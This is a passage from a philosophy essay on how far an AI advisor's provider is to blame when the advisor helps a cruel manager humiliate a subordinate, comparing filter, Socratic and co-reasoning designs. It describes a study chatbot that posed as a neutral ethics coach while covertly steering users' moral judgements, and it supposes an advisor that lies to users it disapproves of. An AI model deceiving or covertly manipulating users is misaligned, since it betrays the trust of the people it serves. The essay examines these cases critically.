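Case reports can't fill this gap by themselves. If the police find that a stalker planned his visits with a chatbot, they learn that AI contributed to what he did, but not whether he would have planned them just as well with a map and a notebook. Even a complete list of such cases would lack a comparison group, like the 300 humiliations. It could also miss cases in which a chatbot calmed somebody down, since those never reach the police.

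We can still guess where advice would matter. A man who has lived with his wife for ten years already knows what frightens her, so an advisor could teach him little about that. It might add more by keeping him to a plan, giving him excuses to tell her relatives, or reassuring him when he felt ashamed. Someone fixated on a stranger knows much less, so help finding information could add a great deal. The manager is probably in between, because he sees his subordinate every day but doesn't know her well.

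### A test that would fit the manager

The experiments on biology, persuasion, cheating and flattery also did not give a value-faithful advisor to cruel people. Their participants were mostly students and paid volunteers, and the AI was a general model or a simple program. For lawful cruelty like the manager's, they do not show whether most of the harm would have happened anyway.

It would be indefensible to give advisors to half of a group of bullies and count the injuries, but researchers could run a similar trial using money. They could find people who will give up part of their own fee to reduce a stranger's, with no gain to themselves, and randomly assign them to four groups with different sources of help: the value-faithful advisor, a search engine, a human helper who is free to refuse, and a rival company's AI. The researchers would measure how much money each group destroyed, and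 could repay the strangers afterwards.

Comparing people who used the advisor with people who used a search engine would show how much the advisor adds to ordinary resources. A comparison with the human helper group would show how much harm people used to prevent by refusing to help, and one with the rival's AI group would help estimate how easily users could replace the advisor. If the researchers also gave the advisor to some people who had shown no interest in hurting anyone, they could see whether it led any of them to start.

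Such an experiment would have limits, because taking two pounds from a stranger is very different from humiliating someone for months, and people who do it for a researcher may be curious rather than cruel. A provider could still commission one before releasing its advisor. Without some evidence of this kind, it would only be guessing if it said the manager would have hurt her just as much without the advisor's help.

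## Whether a different design would reduce the blame

If a trial showed that the advisor made cruel users do much more harm, its provider would have a strong reason to change the design. A new design could reduce the provider's blame by changing what the provider knows about the manager, how much the advice contributes to the humiliation, or how reasonable it was to release the advisor. Changing one of these may not change the others. For example, a provider that stopped keeping records would know less about the manager but help him just as much.

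O'Neill and colleagues distinguish two jobs, aligning users' decisions with their own values and improving those decisions morally. In the manager's case, doing the first would not accomplish the second, because he would improve only if the advisor changed what he valued.

### No limits

An advisor with no limits only helps users act on their own values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical personalised system that compares people's values with their conduct. In its example, Alex cares about her family but has a new job that keeps her away. The system reads her calendar and email, points out that the gaps between her visits are growing, and suggests video calls. Given the manager's calendar, the same software could point out that he had left his subordinate alone for three weeks and suggest a meeting. Seeing this in writing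 might put him off, but nothing in the design makes him more likely to be put off than to book the meeting.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, argue that advisors built on values the user supplies work only for people whose values are already right. In the manager's case, this design doesn't reduce any element of the provider's blame. The provider knows that it will have cruel users, it contributes any improvement its advice makes to his plan, and it has taken no precaution. It could pass the release test only if no precaution were worthwhile, and the other designs are all possible precautions.

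### Filters chosen by experts

Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts choose basic filters, and the advisor would accept the widest possible range of values within them. They argue that people who disagree about ethics still have to live together, and that liberal societies already enforce a few principles on everybody. They don't claim that any morality is objectively true.

Landes and colleagues say in a footnote that these filters would stop anyone from programming the advisor to give immoral advice. That seems too optimistic if the filters cover only killing and stealing, since the manager wants to do neither. In the invented example with a million users, the advisor led to 5,000 extra acts of cruelty a year. If 4% of those involved killing or theft, the filters would prevent at most 200 of them.

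But Giubilini and Savulescu include reciprocal respect among the principles that Western societies enforce. A filter for respect would block the manager's request. It might also block a daughter who wants to tell her father exactly why she is leaving, or a comedian writing about a politician. A narrower rule would prohibit advice whose purpose is to make a particular person suffer. The manager's request openly breaks that rule, whether or not the humiliation is legal.

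The ban on killing and stealing makes releasing the software a little more reasonable, but the cruel user still gets the same help. The rule against deliberate cruelty makes the release much more reasonable, and whenever the rule works, the provider contributes nothing to his cruelty. It doesn't reduce what the provider knows. The software has to recognise a cruel request to refuse it, so the provider may end up with better evidence against him than before. That evidence doesn't count against the provider if the software refused.

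In O'Neill and colleagues' terms, this filter gives up some alignment without producing any improvement. The manager is still as cruel as before, and the provider can no longer promise to help every user live by their own values. That is a real loss to anyone who thought the promise was the purpose of the advisor, but not to the subordinate, who mainly needs the manager to be less effective at hurting her. She would gain more if he became a better person, because then he wouldn't take the same request to a rival company.

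### Questioning him first

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an advisor that questions users instead of working from a fixed set of values. As Landes and colleagues describe it, the advisor supplies facts, asks users what they mean and why they believe it, and points out bias and contradictions. It also advises them on how to carry out their decisions, with examples of what other people did in similar situations.

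Suppose the assistant asks the manager why he wants to humiliate his subordinate, and he says he enjoys it. It asks whether he realises how much she suffers, and he says her suffering is what he enjoys. He has made no factual mistake and hasn't contradicted himself. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, wants the system to stay neutral about substantive values and to insist only on procedural ones, such as being open to reasons. A consistent sadist could satisfy such a system and then hear from it how other managers had humiliated their subordinates. If he also claimed to be a fair boss, the assistant would point out the conflict, but he could resolve it by giving up on fairness.

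This may be too pessimistic, since few people are consistent sadists and some would feel ashamed to type that answer. Conversation also seems able to shift moral judgements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that discussed an immoral event with people who had rated it from 1 to 9. Its instructions called it a neutral ethics coach but told it to push low ratings up and high ones down within about five minutes. To lower a high rating, it was to mention mitigating factors such as the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure of the situation. So the method that might make the manager judge his conduct more harshly could also teach a decent person to excuse it. And if the provider steered him towards kindness, it would give up the neutrality that Lara wants.

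Questioning the manager reduces the provider's contribution only if it changes his mind. If it doesn't, he gets the same help, and it becomes harder for the provider to claim that his purpose was unclear, because its software asked for his reasons, received an honest answer and helped him anyway. Releasing an advisor that questions its users is more reasonable if enough cruel users reconsider, but a provider would need evidence that they do.

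### Reasoning with him

A more recent proposal might make it harder for a cruel user to become kinder. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a personalised advisor that keeps one model of the user as he is and another of the person he wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. If the user says the second model is wrong, he may really have changed his values, or he may be making excuses for not living up to them. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the user and the advisor each give reasons and work out together which it is. If the change is sudden, large and poorly explained, the advisor can demand a stronger justification.

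Lang adds in a footnote that users have to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the values themselves. Suppose the manager sees his subordinate's face fall one afternoon and tells the advisor that evening that he no longer wants to hurt anyone. The change is large, sudden and barely explained, so the advisor would ask whether he is just tired. He would never have to justify his cruelty, because he declared it when he signed up.

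Lang leaves room for a better outcome. He accepts that an impulse the user doesn't yet endorse may be the start of a new value, and he mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong to do so. The manager's pity could be such an impulse, but so could a new taste for crueller methods, and the design treats both the same way.

Lang discusses repugnant values through the example of a eugenicist who sincerely favours coerced sterilisation. One of his replies is to accept such users as a consequence of dual-use technology. He is more persuaded by the reply that co-reasoning makes people scrutinise themselves rigorously. If bad values tend not to survive scrutiny, the eugenicist should end up better than he would have alone. Lang also suggests that people give up a value more decisively after trying to live by it and being disappointed.

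Scrutiny might well work on the eugenicist, whose programme depends on beliefs about disability that he could come to doubt, but the manager's enjoyment doesn't depend on a belief of that kind. Waiting for him to be disappointed is also a poor plan when other people are harmed in the meantime, especially if the advisor is good at preventing disappointment. So for a user like the manager, co-reasoning affects the provider's blame much as Socratic questioning does. The provider learns more about what he wants, and its contribution falls only if he reforms.

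### Inspiring him and giving no instructions

Landes and colleagues divide advisors into authority machines, which tell people what to do, and inspiration machines, which help them make up their own minds. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so she sees for herself. They consider Lara and Deckers's assistant the most promising inspiration machine. A stricter version would drop the assistant's advice on how to carry out decisions. It might ask the manager how he would feel if someone treated his sister this way, then leave him to think about it.

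An advisor that gives no instructions gives the manager no plan for Thursday's meeting, so its provider contributes less and releasing it is more reasonable. But an advisor can convey a method without giving instructions, just as Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining by pointing instead of telling her. If the advisor asked the manager when his subordinate seemed least sure of herself, the question would give him his method.

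He might even learn more this way. Landes and colleagues prefer inspiration partly because it produces understanding, which people can apply to new situations and keep using without the machine. A manager who has worked out why one remark hurt her can think of more by himself, whereas one who only follows instructions has to keep asking the advisor.

The subject of the questions therefore matters more than the absence of instructions. Asking the manager whether to hurt his subordinate might do some good, but asking him how to do it almost certainly won't. Landes and colleagues clearly have the first kind of question in mind, since they count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives, including their willingness to consider the interests of others. An advisor that asked only such questions would have the best chance of improving the manager. But it would also be taking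 his subordinate's side, so it would no longer be value-faithful. He would probably find it irritating and stop using it, and then it would protect her about as well as a filter.

### Whether filtering makes the provider answerable for the rest

A provider that serves everyone can say it judges nobody, but one that refuses some requests seems to have approved the rest, so it may become answerable for them. If a panel bans advice on theft but allows advice on humiliating people, the subordinate who is humiliated can ask why the panel did not protect her.

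American courts once reasoned similarly about online services. In 1991, a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, much like a bookshop that hadn't read its stock. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe, as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards for offensive language. Congress changed the rule the following year so that services could remove offensive material without becoming liable for what they left up.

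The best reply to the objection is that no provider can avoid taking control. O'Neill and colleagues point out that even for a personalised advisor, somebody has to decide which options it considers and in what order it presents them. Serving all values alike is another such choice, so a provider that makes it has as much control as one that filters, and has to answer for how it used that control.

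Filtering gives a provider more to explain, but that doesn't make it more to blame. A council that puts a lifeguard on one beach may have to explain why it left the next one unguarded, but it has still done better than a council that hired no lifeguards.

In some cases a filter could increase the blame. If the panel discussed bullying and allowed it because refusing would lose customers, the provider could not claim that nobody had thought of people like the manager. A filter can also make other people careless. Suppose the manager's employer buys the advisor for all its staff because the provider advertises it as safe, and then stops looking into complaints about him. His subordinate might be worse off than without a filter. The provider would deserve blame for that, though mostly because it advertised the advisor as safe.

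### People with unpopular but decent values

Lang also responds to the eugenicist case by suggesting a filter on values outside the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in present-day debate. This filter would measure how popular a value is, which is a poor guide to whether it is decent. In 1950, it would have turned away many gay men who wanted advice on living openly, and might have served a father who ruled his family by fear. Lang concedes that it would let through some values that seem not worth choosing, such as those of young people who want to be online influencers and may become vainer with help. It would probably let the manager through too, because many offices reward a taste for dominance.

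Giubilini and Savulescu consider people a filter refuses by mistake, such as someone who must steal to save another person from starving. They answer that these cases are very rare, and that people who know the advisor's limits are no worse off than they would be without it. That answer is fair to someone who needs to steal bread once, but less fair to a group whose whole way of life the panel dislikes, because its members would go without help that their neighbours got every day.

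A provider can avoid misjudging most people with unusual values by filtering their requests instead of their values. A strict vegan, a nun and a woman who has cut off her family may hold values that a panel finds odd, but they rarely ask how to make someone suffer. Some decent people do ask, such as a union organiser who wants to shame an employer in public, or a widow who wants the driver who killed her husband to feel what he did. The panel would sometimes get such cases wrong, so it should publish its rules and let people appeal.

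The manager's case is far from that borderline as long as he is honest about what he wants. He may soon learn to ask for help with "frank feedback" instead. If the software then helps him despite the provider's serious effort to detect such requests, the provider is less to blame, although the manager's subordinate suffers just as much.

### When he will do it anyway

Refusing isn't always best for the victim. Suppose the manager writes that nothing will stop him from telling his subordinate tomorrow, in front of the whole team, that she is a failure. The advisor could say that it won't help him hurt her, but that if he goes ahead, he should speak to her in private and not mention her family.

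Lepora and Goodin's doctor, who told the soldier to use condoms, faced a far worse case. On their account, advice like hers can be both complicity and harm reduction. But as with Gardner's burglar, making the wrong less bad excuses the helper only if that was why they helped. A company that wrote the manager a milder speech to keep his subscription couldn't claim that it had been protecting the woman the speech was aimed at.

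The soldier could take the doctor's advice and still do what he wanted, but the manager wants his subordinate to suffer, so any advice that spares her is bad by his standards. A value-faithful advisor can't recommend it. A less faithful one could recommend it and say openly that it was departing from his values, but he might ignore it. It could also lie and tell him that a private humiliation hurts more. This might work, but if an advisor deceives the users it disapproves of, everyone else has a reason to distrust it.

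The advisor also can't easily tell whether he would do it anyway. Suppose that humiliating her does 100 units of harm, and that advice would cut this to 60 but also remove his last hesitation, making him certain to go ahead. The advice then reduces the expected harm only if there was more than a 60% chance that he would have done it without the advice. If the chance was 90%, the expected harm falls from 90 units to 60, but if it was 50%, the expected harm rises from 50 to 60. Users who discover that claiming to be determined gets them help can make that claim whether or not it is true.

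A provider can deal with this by giving only advice that would do no damage if the claim were false. Telling the manager not to do it in front of other people gives him nothing to use against her, even if he was undecided, whereas a milder script for the meeting would. A provider that offered only the warning would deserve little or no blame, even if he went ahead.
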